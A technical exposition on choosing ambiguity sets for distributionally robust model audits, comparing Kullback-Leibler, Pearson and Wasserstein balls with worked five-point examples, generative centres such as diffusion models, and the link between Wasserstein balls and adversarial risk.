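A Kullback-Leibler or Pearson ball centred on the raw sample excludes every input the auditor did not collect. A ball with a different centre can include inputs absent from the data. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) reaches the same conclusion in a related problem, where the result for a new observation under Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on whether that observation is in the support of the nominal distribution.

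The auditor can therefore keep the divergence and replace the centre with a sample blurred by noise, a fitted density or a generative model. Smooth centres have been used since the method began. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), Kullback-Leibler sets were first used in robust optimisation for a portfolio choice problem, with a Gaussian distribution at the centre.

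### Smoothing the five points

In the five-point example, the auditor can replace each input with a Gaussian curve of standard deviation $s$:

$$\hat{P}_s = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} N(i, s^2)$$

A draw from this distribution is one of the five inputs, chosen at random, plus noise. The support is now the whole real line, so it includes 7, even though 7 is still absent from the data. With $s = 0.5$, the centre gives the failure region, 6 and above, a probability of about 0.46%. Nearly all of this probability comes from adding noise to the input 5, which is two standard deviations below 6.

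Let $p$ be the probability of failure under the centre and $q$ the highest probability of failure in the ball. For an error rate, the worst-case distribution rescales the density by one factor inside the failure region and another outside it, so $q$ solves

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r$$

At $r = 0.1$, this gives a worst-case error of 6.0%. Kuhn and colleagues report Hu and Hong's general version, in which limiting the worst-case probability of failure in a Kullback-Leibler ball is equivalent to setting a stricter limit on the probability of failure under the central distribution alone.

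The worst-case distribution multiplies the density above 6 by about 13, so its failing inputs stay close to the data, at 6.2 on average. A Hellinger ball around the raw sample could equally have placed them at 6,000. But the auditor now needs losses for inputs that nobody collected, which means generating the inputs, running the model on them and establishing the right answers. With $s = 0.5$, about one generated input in 220 exposes the failure.

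### The noise level sets the answer

All rows of the table use the same data and a radius of 0.1, but each has a different centre. The centre in the last row is a single normal curve fitted to the five inputs, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.41.

| Centre | Probability of 6 or more | Worst-case error, Kullback-Leibler | Worst-case error, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
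| Noise, $s = 0.1$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.0021 | $3.9 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Noise, $s = 0.25$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.015 | 0.0008 |
| Noise, $s = 0.5$ | 0.0046 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Noise, $s = 1$ | 0.037 | 0.147 | 0.096 |
| Fitted normal curve | 0.017 | 0.101 | 0.058 |

The same model has a worst-case error of 0.2% or 15% under Kullback-Leibler divergence, depending on the noise level. The auditor chose that level, so a report that gives only the radius omits a choice that greatly affects the result.

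*Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) shows that, for a single Gaussian centre whose noise has standard deviation $s$, the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence of any distribution whose mean lies a distance $d$ from the centre's mean is exactly $d^2/(2s^2)$. Halving $s$ therefore quadruples this minimum. In many dimensions, the minimum becomes prohibitively large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in pixel units, shifting the cloud around one CIFAR-10 image onto another at the average distance of 4,838 requires a divergence of about 117,000 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Adding pixel noise to the centre therefore extends the ball to little more than grainy copies of the audit images.

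The worst-case error also depends on the shape of the noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the second model, which fails only above one million, has a worst-case error of about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ at radius 0.1, so the audit now distinguishes it from the model that fails at 6. Cauchy noise has much heavier tails. If it is scaled so that half of its values fall within 0.5 of zero, the second model's worst-case error rises to 1%. Five numbers between 1 and 5 are not enough to determine which tail is right.

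With a graded loss, the tail of the centre distribution can determine whether the worst-case expected loss is finite. Brenner and Amin (2026) state in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* that the centre must give $\exp(\text{loss}/\lambda)$ a finite expectation for some positive $\lambda$. If the loss is $x - 5$ above 5, Gaussian noise on the whole real line meets this condition, but Cauchy noise does not.

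### A language model as the centre

Suppose the auditor wants to test a spam filter on messages nobody has sent yet, and uses a language model as the centre of the ball. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or word fragment) and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite score is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a complete string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end marker, so every finite string of the model's tokens also has a positive probability. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the model therefore formally excludes none of these strings.

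The ball again excludes some strings if the auditor samples with a rule that discards unlikely tokens, as many systems do by default. The centre is then the truncated distribution, which assigns probability zero to any string that uses a discarded token.

Now take a string with probability $10^{-30}$ and a candidate distribution that puts 1% of its mass there, reducing everything else in proportion. In Kullback-Leibler divergence the price is

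$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-30}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.645 - 0.010 \approx 0.63 \text{ nats}$$

In Pearson chi-square it is roughly

$$\frac{0.01^2}{10^{-30}} = 10^{26}$$

A probability of $10^{-30}$ is ordinary for text. A 100-token message has about that probability if each token has probability 1/2 given the ones before it. For a message twice as long, with probability $10^{-60}$, a distribution that gives the message 1% probability has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.33 nats and a Pearson divergence of $10^{56}$ from the centre. At radius 0.1, a distribution can give the original string, with probability $10^{-30}$, at most 0.16% under Kullback-Leibler divergence and about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ under Pearson.

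Nominal probability, rather than support, now limits what the ball can contain. The penalty for shifting probability onto an unlikely string grows with the reciprocal of its nominal probability under Pearson divergence, but only with the logarithm of that reciprocal under Kullback-Leibler. In practice, a Pearson ball of ordinary radius still excludes almost every particular string, while a Kullback-Leibler ball lets almost any string receive a small share of the probability.

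Even though the ball covers the string, the auditor would need around $10^{30}$ messages to find it by ordinary sampling. A single string is also rarely the right unit. If the filter fails on every message written in some unusual style, the relevant $p$ is the total probability of that style, which may be large enough to sample.

### Centres learned from the data

A parametric density is the simplest learned centre. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) puts a Kullback-Leibler ball around each density in a family and weights the family's parameters by their posterior distribution to account for uncertainty about which density fits best.

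Brenner and Amin extend the idea to generative models such as normalizing flows, which turn Gaussian noise into data through an invertible function. Their worst case can raise the weight of costly unrecorded events, in proportion to their probability under the model. They use this method to make decisions under uncertainty, and can include only a few scenarios in each calculation. A random sample of that size would probably miss the rare events that matter most, so their algorithm alternates between solving the problem and drawing new scenarios near the current worst case. It weights the scenarios to correct for the biased sampling.

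They tested the method on stocking several products and on expanding the capacity of a 20-zone power network. When data were scarce and the model captured structure that holds beyond them, the ball with the learned centre gave lower costs under distribution shift than a ball centred on the raw data, and similar costs without shift. The advantage faded with more data, or when the shift departed from that structure. The method also lacks the finite-sample guarantees of a ball centred on the data, and they chose the radius empirically.

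An auditor could use the same sampler on a fixed model, but it relies on differences in loss to guide its search. If the loss is an error rate and the initial sample contains no failures, every draw has the same loss, so the sampler can't determine where to search next.

A generative model may not cover the whole domain either. A generator that turns 128 random numbers into an image of 3,072 pixel values, with no noise added at the end, can produce only a thin surface within the space of images. A Kullback-Leibler ball centred on the generator's distribution excludes any distribution that puts probability off that surface.

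### 3D-Learning and the diffusion ambiguity set

Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, let the generative model itself vary. A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing the gradual addition of noise to training examples. Its score-matching loss $J$ measures how badly it does this. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $P_\theta$ that the network can generate while keeping this loss on the training data $S_0$ within a budget:

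$$\{P_\theta : J(\theta, S_0) \le \epsilon\}$$

This is not a Kullback-Leibler ball around a new centre. Under technical conditions, a low expected score-matching loss bounds the reverse divergence, $D_{KL}(P_0 \| P_\theta)$, by $\epsilon$ plus terms that don't depend on $\theta$. Here $P_0$ is the distribution behind the training data. A reverse Kullback-Leibler ball admits unseen inputs wherever they lie. Even if the extra terms were zero, a bound of 0.03 nats would let about 3% of the probability go anywhere. Any realism in the generated data must therefore come mostly from the network and the way the search alters it.

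The search starts from a diffusion model fitted to the training data and fine-tunes the last 10 of its 500 denoising steps to worsen the predictor's decisions. A penalty grows whenever $J$ exceeds the budget. The predictor then trains on data from the altered diffusion model, and the fine-tuning and training repeat.

Wen and colleagues applied this to provisioning computing capacity for language-model services, using Microsoft's Azure traces of token counts from 2023 and 2024. They trained on 751 sequences from a conversation service in 2023 and tested on seven datasets, including coding workloads and mixtures of services and years. They measured regret, the share of the best achievable net benefit that a method loses. The baselines were ordinary decision-focused training, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein robust training, and data augmentation by either blanking out values (cutout) or adding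 Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Regret, 2023 conversations | Average regret, seven test sets | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Learning | 0.052 | 0.164 | 0.314 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.507 |
| Wasserstein | 0.068 | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| Cutout | 0.097 | 0.277 | 0.522 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.095 | 0.292 | 0.564 |
| Ordinary | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.683 |

3D-Learning had the lowest regret on all seven test sets. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its ability to generate varied samples that lie beyond the training support but remain consistent with the data. The conversation column makes that explanation less certain, because those test data come from practically the same distribution as the training data. 3D-Learning still cut regret on them by 60% relative to ordinary training, slightly more than its 55% cut in average regret. At least part of the gain may therefore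 come from better training in general.

The method's budget was also tuned for average performance, which was best at about $\epsilon = 0.03$ and got worse on either side. An auditor can't choose a budget this way, because the worst-case risk of a fixed model never falls as the budget grows. The auditor could drop the training step and keep the search for a bad distribution, but that search is non-convex and may stop before it reaches the worst one. The risk it finds is then a lower bound on the worst case within the set.

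### Other generative ambiguity sets

3D-Learning builds on *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025), which introduced the diffusion set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extended it to variational autoencoders, which compress inputs into a few random variables and reconstruct them. On 14 test sets of electricity data, the diffusion version had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training and 0.0230 for the best competitor, which uses a Wasserstein ball inside a generator's compressed space. The 2025 paper reports the same diffusion results, so the two papers do not confirm them independently.

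Wen and Yang also analyse how a limited network affects the search error. If the network can only get within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of some possible test distribution, their bound on that error grows by $\Gamma$ times the steepest slope of the loss. The error rate in the five-point example jumps from 0 to 1 at 6, so its steepest slope is infinite and the bound gives no useful limit.

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that a reconstruction loss averaged over all training situations does not necessarily control the distribution in the situation at hand. Their set can start from any generator that produces samples, even a proprietary one, and limits the adversary to a chosen family of generators. A smoothed transport distance, estimated from samples, sets the radius. Their method cut regret by 60% in rare inventory situations and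 collisions by 50% in a navigation task, compared with decisions based on the original generator. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) describes another combination, in which a learned function moves a generator's samples towards higher loss, with a penalty on the squared distance they move.

### What the centre assumes where there are no data

A generative centre is a guess about regions without data, and the usual training criterion barely tests that guess. Maximising the likelihood minimises $D_{KL}(P_0 \| P_\theta)$, which heavily penalises a model that assigns too little probability to observed inputs. But wrongly moving 1% of the model's probability to a region where the source has no probability increases the divergence by only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per observation.

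Mixing 1% of any distribution on inputs of 6 or more into the smoothed centre with $s = 0.5$ raises the worst-case error at radius 0.1 from 6.0% to 9.4%. Yet the two centres can hardly be told apart from a sample of five.

A learned density can be misleading on unfamiliar inputs. For example, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, describe normalizing flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs that give higher likelihood to SVHN, a collection of house-number images. When one image is drawn at random from each collection, the house number has the lower likelihood less than 10% of the time. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists this paradox as a limitation of likelihood-based detection.

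It would be natural to conclude that a Kullback-Leibler ball around such a flow contains house numbers at a low price. That does not follow. The price of a distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(Q \| P_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta(X)] - H(Q)$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of how spread out it is. Simple, similar images have low entropy, so their price can be high even when their density is high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, trace the paradox to the same gap between where a model's density is highest and where its samples typically fall. In a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, the density peaks at the origin, yet a sample lands within 5 units of it with probability below $10^{-13}$. Kim and Yoon also cite proofs that the paradox can occur with a perfectly fitted density,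 so it is not evidence by itself that the centre is wrong.

To calculate how far a new kind of input diverges from the centre, an auditor needs the entropy of that kind as well as its density under the model, and entropy is hard to estimate for images or text. It is easier to repeat the audit with several centres that fit held-out data about equally well. If the worst-case risk changes as much as it does in the five-point table, the result depends mainly on the choice of centre.

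## Checking what a Wasserstein ball can contain

A Wasserstein ball can include unseen inputs even when it is centred on the raw sample, so the auditor doesn't have to smooth the data or train a generator first. The ball limits how far probability can move, so inputs close to the data can receive a large share of it but remote inputs only a little. Before computing a worst case, the auditor needs to know how far the inputs of concern lie from the data and how quickly the permitted share falls with that distance.

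### Couplings and transport cost

A coupling is a complete plan for turning the nominal distribution into a candidate distribution $Q$ by moving probability from one input to another. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(x, x')$ in which $x$ follows the nominal distribution and $x'$ follows $Q$. In the five-point example, a coupling specifies where each input's probability of 0.2 goes.

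Let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, for $p \ge 1$, uses $d(x,x')^p$ as its ground cost, the price of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $x'$. It is the $p$-th root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(\hat{P}_n, Q) = \left(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(x, x')^p\big]\right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, $W_p$ depends more on the longest moves of probability. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) defines the infinite-order distance $W_\infty$ as the limit of $W_p$. This distance is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when some coupling moves no probability farther than $\varepsilon$, regardless of how much probability moves.

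The total variation ball is a special case of the Wasserstein ball. Gao and Kleywegt note that the Wasserstein distance of order 1 equals total variation if any two different inputs are one unit apart. A Wasserstein ball differs from a total variation ball only when some pairs of different inputs are farther apart than others.

### How much probability can reach a distant input

A ball of radius $r$ and order $p$ contains $Q$ if some plan has a total cost of at most $r^p$. Moving probability $m$ over a distance $d$ uses $m\,d^p$ of that budget, so

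$$m \le \left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^p$$

The amount moved also can't exceed the probability available at the starting point. Doubling the distance halves the probability that can arrive if the order is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the order is 2. The limit is positive at every finite distance, so at any positive radius, every input in the domain can receive some probability. In an infinite-order ball, inputs farther than $r$ from all the data receive none, and those within $r$ of a data point can receive all of that point's probability.

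A Wasserstein ball can allow drastic changes to individual inputs even if it permits them only with low probability. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, an order-1 ball of radius 49 contains distributions in which 1% of the images are replaced with others at the average distance of 4,838 units. In an infinite-order ball of the same radius, every image must stay within 49 units of one the auditor collected.

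The ball also contains continuous distributions, which a Kullback-Leibler ball around a sample excludes. For example, spreading the probability at each of the five points evenly over the half unit on either side gives the uniform distribution from 0.5 to 5.5. The probability moves 0.25 on average, so this distribution is at an order-1 distance of 0.25 from the sample. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, a Wasserstein ball with a suitable radius can therefore contain the true continuous distribution with a stated confidence.

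A finite-order ball can include distributions that put probability on any given input, but it can't include every distribution. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its average distance from the data is infinite, so it is outside every ball of finite radius. A Gaussian distribution is inside any finite-order ball with a large enough radius, but it is outside every infinite-order ball of finite radius because it gives some probability to inputs at every distance.

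### Worst-case errors in the five-point example

In the example, the model fails at 6 and above, so the input 5 is one unit from the nearest failure, the input 4 is two units away, and so on. The table gives the worst-case error for three Wasserstein orders, using the absolute difference between inputs as the distance.

| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0 |
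| 0.4 | 30% | 16% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 24% | 0 |
| 1 | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 67.5% | 40% |

At order 1, the radius limits the sum of each probability moved times the distance it moves. A radius of 0.2 is just enough to move all the probability from 5 to 6, because $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. A radius of 0.4 also allows half of the probability at 4 to move to 6, because $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and the error rises to 30%. At radius 0.6, all the probability at 4 can move to 6, and the error is 40%.

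The order-1 ball of radius 0.2 also contains the distribution formed by moving a probability of 0.002 from 5 to 105, since $0.002 \times 100 = 0.2$. This distribution produces an error of 0.2%, so it is far from the worst case. At order 2, the same radius allows a probability of at most 0.000004 to be moved from 5 to 105.

The worst-case error falls from left to right in each row because $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, so at a fixed radius, a ball of higher order is a subset of a ball of lower order. At infinite order, the error is zero for every radius below 1 and jumps to 20% at radius 1.

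These results depend on where the model fails. If it failed only above one million, the worst-case error at order 1 and radius 0.2 would be about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, instead of 20%. An f-divergence ball around the same five points gives the same worst-case error for both models. An audit with a Wasserstein ball can also detect failures between data points. If the model failed only from 3.4 to 3.6, the points 3 and 4 would each be 0.4 units from the nearest failure, so a radius of 0.16 at order 1 would give a worst-case error of 40%.

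As with any ambiguity set, the ball cannot reach failures outside the declared input domain.

### How each data point moves in the worst case

Gao and Kleywegt prove that a minimisation over a single number $\lambda$ can replace the search over infinitely many distributions:

$$\sup_{W_p(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda r^p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{x}\big[\ell(x) - \lambda\, d(x, x_i)^p\big] \right\}$$

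This equality is called strong duality. For a given $\lambda$, each data point moves to the input where the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost is highest, and stays where it is if no move increases that difference. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives the value at which the worst-case moves fit the budget.

In the example with order 1 and radius 0.4, the multiplier on distance is 0.5. Moving the input 5 to 6 raises the loss by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.5, so all of its probability moves. Moving the input 4 to 6 also raises the loss by 1 but adds a penalty of 1, so moving and staying are equally good, and the worst-case distribution can split that input's probability between 4 and 6. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 don't move. The right-hand side of the formula is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which matches the 30% in the table.

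The Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint also measures how sensitive the worst-case error is to the radius. Near a radius of 0.4, each extra 0.01 adds half a percentage point to the error.

The theorem covers every finite order from 1 upwards and any nominal distribution with a finite moment of that order. Inputs may come from any complete, separable metric space, including spaces of event histories as well as ordinary vectors. The loss must be upper semi-continuous, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. An error that begins at exactly 6 satisfies this.

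The loss also must not grow faster than the ground cost. If the loss is $(x-5)^2$ above 5 and zero elsewhere, the worst-case risk at order 1 is infinite for every positive radius. Moving a probability of $0.2/D$ over a distance $D$ uses a budget of 0.2 but produces an expected loss of $0.2D$, which grows without limit as $D$ increases. At order 2 and radius 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.04.

With a loss that grows more slowly, such as $x - 5$ above 5, the worst-case risk in an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 is 0.1 whether the domain ends at 100, ends at 1,000 or is the whole real line. In a total variation ball, it depended on where the domain ended. In general, if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case risk in an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ exceeds the measured risk by at most $Lr$. For an error rate, the loss jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite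 $L$ exists and the exact calculation is necessary.

### The structure of the worst case, and when it has none

If a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ data points, there is one with at most $n + 1$ support points. Gao and Kleywegt show that each data point's probability either stays in place or moves together to one new point, except that at most one data point's probability may be split between two points. In the example, the worst-case distribution at order 1 and radius 0.4 gives probability 0.2 to each of the inputs 1, 2 and 3, 0.1 to 4 and 0.3 to 6.

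The worst-case error rate is simple to calculate once the auditor knows how far each correctly handled input is from the nearest failure. The auditor sorts the inputs by that distance and moves them to failure, closest first, until the budget runs out. For the last input, only part of its probability weight may move. The distances can be hard to find when the model is a neural network with thousands of input values.

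The worst-case distribution may contain only inputs the auditor already has. Suppose the model is also wrong at 3, so the measured error is 20%. A radius of 0.2 at order 1 raises the worst-case error to 40%. Moving all the probability from 5 to 6 produces this error, but so does moving all of it from 2 or 4 to 3, since each option moves 20% of the probability a distance of 1. A solver may return any of these distributions, so a rise in the worst-case error alone is not evidence of an undiscovered failure.

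Gao and Kleywegt also give examples with no worst-case distribution, in which the loss is zero at first and then grows in a straight line. To adapt one to the five points, let the loss be $x - 6$ above 6 and zero elsewhere, with order 1 and radius 0.2. If the budget moves a probability of $0.2/D$ from 5 to $5 + D$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{0.2}{D}(D - 1) = 0.2 - \frac{0.2}{D}$$

Moving probability to 105 gives an expected loss of 0.198, and moving it to 1,005 gives 0.1998. As the destination gets farther away and less probability moves there, the expected loss approaches 0.2 but never reaches it. An auditor who asks a solver for the worst input will therefore get whatever extreme value the solver stopped at. Order 2 penalizes distance more heavily, so a worst case exists. It moves a probability of 0.01 from 5 to 7, which gives an expected loss of 0.01.

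More generally, when inputs are real vectors, a worst-case distribution exists whenever the optimal $\lambda$ is greater than the rate at which the loss grows relative to $d^p$ far from the data. If the two are equal, as in the order-1 example, existence depends on finer details.

The worst case may also be unattainable when the failure region excludes its boundary. If the model were right at 6 but wrong at every larger value, the order-1 risk at radius 0.2 would still be 20%, because distributions in the ball can place a probability as close to 20% as desired just above 6, although none reaches 20% exactly. Gao and Kleywegt prove that at finite order and positive radius, the worst-case probability of failure is the same whether or not the failure region includes its boundary.

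### Infinite order and adversarial examples

In research on adversarial examples, the usual measure of robustness is adversarial risk. An attacker may move each input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and the model's loss is the highest one the attacker can cause. Averaged over the data, this equals the worst-case risk over an infinite-order ball:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(X)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{d(x, x_i) \le \varepsilon} \ell(x)$$

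For a finite sample, every distribution in the ball keeps each data point's probability within $\varepsilon$ of that point, so the point's contribution to the expected loss can't exceed the highest loss in its neighbourhood. This bound can't be lowered, because moving each point to an input in its neighbourhood with a loss arbitrarily close to that maximum gives a distribution in the ball. An attack that searches around each test image is therefore a search for a worst-case distribution in the infinite-order ball.

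*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) credits Staib and Jegelka with publishing an early version of this equivalence. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. The 2018 paper also shows that the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of any finite order is at least as high as the adversarial risk at the same radius. Passing a pointwise attack test is therefore a weaker result than passing a finite-order Wasserstein audit of the same radius.

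Pydi and Jog give the conditions for general nominal distributions. For vectors of real numbers, the equality holds whenever the loss is Lebesgue measurable, as practically any computable loss is. In more general spaces, it holds for a slightly narrower class of losses that includes every Borel measurable one. If the loss is also upper semi-continuous, a deterministic rule that assigns each input one destination attains the worst case, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing destinations at random.

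Their results matter because competing definitions of adversarial risk can differ at the boundary of the failure region. Some papers count an input as vulnerable if its distance to the failure region is at most $\varepsilon$. This definition agrees with the formula above when the inputs have a density, but the empirical distribution of an audit sample does not have one. Suppose again that the model is right at 6 and wrong above it. The input 5 is at distance 1 from the failure region, but no input within 1 unit of 5 makes the model fail. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the distance-based definition gives an adversarial error of 20%, while the true value is zero.

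The usual definition also assumes that a moved input keeps its original label. Pydi and Jog point out that, with two classes, even a perfect classifier then has positive adversarial risk unless inputs from the two classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. For example, if an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, the audit counts the correct answer, 8, as an error. The same problem affects finite-order balls, which let a small share of inputs move much farther. An auditor who reports failures on moved inputs has to check that the original labels still apply.

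### Fixing the price instead of the budget

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) applies this dual formula to neural network training. It fixes the multiplier $\lambda$ instead of the radius. For each training example, the method searches for the altered input that maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost, then trains the network on that input. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, this penalised loss has a single peak, so gradient steps can find it reliably. A large $\lambda$ permits only small changes to the input, so the method's guarantees apply mainly to small shifts.

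Fixing the price is also useful for an audit because one calculation gives an upper bound for every radius. By the dual formula, the worst-case risk at radius $r$ is at most $\lambda r^p$ plus the average of the highest penalised losses. Take $\lambda = 0.75$ and order 1 in the five-point example. Only the input 5 gains by moving, and its net gain is 0.25, so the average is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ and the bound is

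$$0.75\,r + 0.05$$

At radius 0.2, the bound is 20%, which equals the exact worst-case error. At radius 0.4, it is 35%, while the exact error is 30%. The bound is tight at the radius the moves use and looser elsewhere. It is valid only if the search has found the true maximum for every data point, and gradient steps can't search on an error rate because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Some methods still use the penalty, such as the one described earlier that moves a generator's samples towards higher loss, while others have returned to an explicit budget. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) presents an attack on neural networks that choose trades to offset the risk of financial options. The attack shares a single transport budget across all the simulated price histories in the data, instead of allowing each the same maximum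 change.

When the radius is small, the worst-case attack at order 2 moves each data point a distance proportional to the steepness of the loss at that point. As the order goes to infinity, the radius limits how far each point can move separately, and the attack becomes an ordinary pointwise one. An attacker with a finite-order budget can therefore concentrate on the data points where a small change increases the loss most.

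Their search moves each data point without splitting it. He and colleagues prove that for a loss with bounded steepness, the error from not splitting shrinks faster than the radius. The result does not carry over to error rates. At order 1 and radius 0.1, the exact worst case in the five-point example takes half of the probability at 5 and moves it to 6, for an error rate of 10%. Moving the whole point would require a radius of 0.2, so a search without splitting would report an error rate of zero.

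### From pointwise checks to distributional guarantees

Pointwise robustness up to some distance also limits the damage a finite-order shift can do. Suppose the auditor has checked the neighbourhood of every input out to distance $A$. Any plan in an order-1 ball has an average move of at most $r$. If a share $s$ of the probability moves farther than $A$, these moves contribute at least $sA$ to the average, so $s \le r/A$, which is Markov's inequality.

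Now consider an input on which the model fails after the move. If it moved at most $A$, a failure lay within $A$ of its starting point. If it moved farther, it belongs to the share that the inequality limits. Together, these two cases give, for every $Q$ in the ball,

$$Q(\text{failure}) \le \hat{P}_n(\text{a failure lies within } A) + \frac{r}{A}$$

At order $p$, the last term becomes $(r/A)^p$. The table compares this bound with the exact order-1 results for the five points. "Just below 1" means the bound approaches the stated value as $A$ approaches 1 from below.

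| Radius | $A$ just below 1 | $A$ just below 2 | $A$ just below 3 | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 53% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Even with the best of these three distances, the bound is exact only at radius 0.2 and is 10 percentage points too high at the other two radii. Increasing $A$ lowers $r/A$ but raises the pointwise error. The bound is too high because it doesn't count short moves toward the radius, so it lets long moves use all of it.

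*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to models trained on data from one source and used on another, such as a device designed with a simulator and deployed in the real world. It assumes that the user knows an upper limit on the order-1 distance between the two sources. For models fitted by certain kinds of convex optimisation, it bounds the adversarial error from the training data alone, by counting the training points that have a failure in their neighbourhood or lie on the edge of the fitted model's tolerance. It then adds the distance between the sources, divided by $A$, to get a final bound that holds with a chosen confidence.

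In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the result to reachable sets, which describe where a moving system, such as a vehicle, may be at each future step. They estimate these sets from recorded trajectories, allowing each recording to change by up to a fixed distance. When a new trajectory comes from a shifted distribution, the probability that it leaves the sets is at most the adversarial bound plus the Wasserstein radius divided by that distance.

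They tested the bound on a simulated two-dimensional system. In each of five experiments, they estimated the sets from 1,000 trajectories and tested them on 3,000 from a shifted distribution. The shift changed the average starting position by 0.01 in each coordinate, increased the spread of starting positions by 5% and slightly altered the random disturbances. They calculated that the shifted distribution lay within a Wasserstein distance of 0.0243 of the original. The share of trajectories that left the sets stayed below the bound for all three set shapes.

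This simulation is limited evidence that the bound is useful. The theorem already guarantees the bound with high confidence, so the simulation mainly checks that the assumptions and the code are correct. It also used one mild shift rather than the worst distribution in the ball. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the ratio can become large for bigger shifts unless the pointwise distance is adjusted. To keep the ratio at 5%, that distance must be 20 times the Wasserstein radius, or about 0.49 in their experiment.

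An auditor with a finished model can use the same inequality without relying on how the model was trained. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 fresh inputs from the true source and proves for each that no failure lies within distance $A$ of it. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of the source's inputs have a failure that close. The error on any distribution within order-1 distance $r$ of the source is then at most about 0.03% plus $r/A$. This bound is centred on the true distribution rather than the sample, so it also accounts for inputs the sample missed by chance. The auditor must fix $A$ in advance or use a stricter confidence level when trying several values. Each input needs a proof rather than just a failed attack, because a stronger attack might still find a failure within $A$.

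### Which shifts count as small

The main argument for the Wasserstein distance is that it treats small changes to inputs as small changes to the distribution. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with three versions of a photograph, each described by the number of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. The nominal distribution comes from a low-contrast copy. The true image has the same content with darker blacks and brighter whites. A third, pathological image is so dark that little detail is visible.

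| Distance from the low-contrast copy | True image | Pathological image |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein distance, order 1 | 30.7 | 84.0 |

The pathological image is closer to the nominal image in Kullback-Leibler divergence than the true image is, so any Kullback-Leibler ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the pathological one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 contains the true image but not the pathological one, because raising the contrast shifts most pixels by a few dozen grey levels, while darkening the whole image shifts many of them much farther. Kullback-Leibler divergence does not measure these distances.

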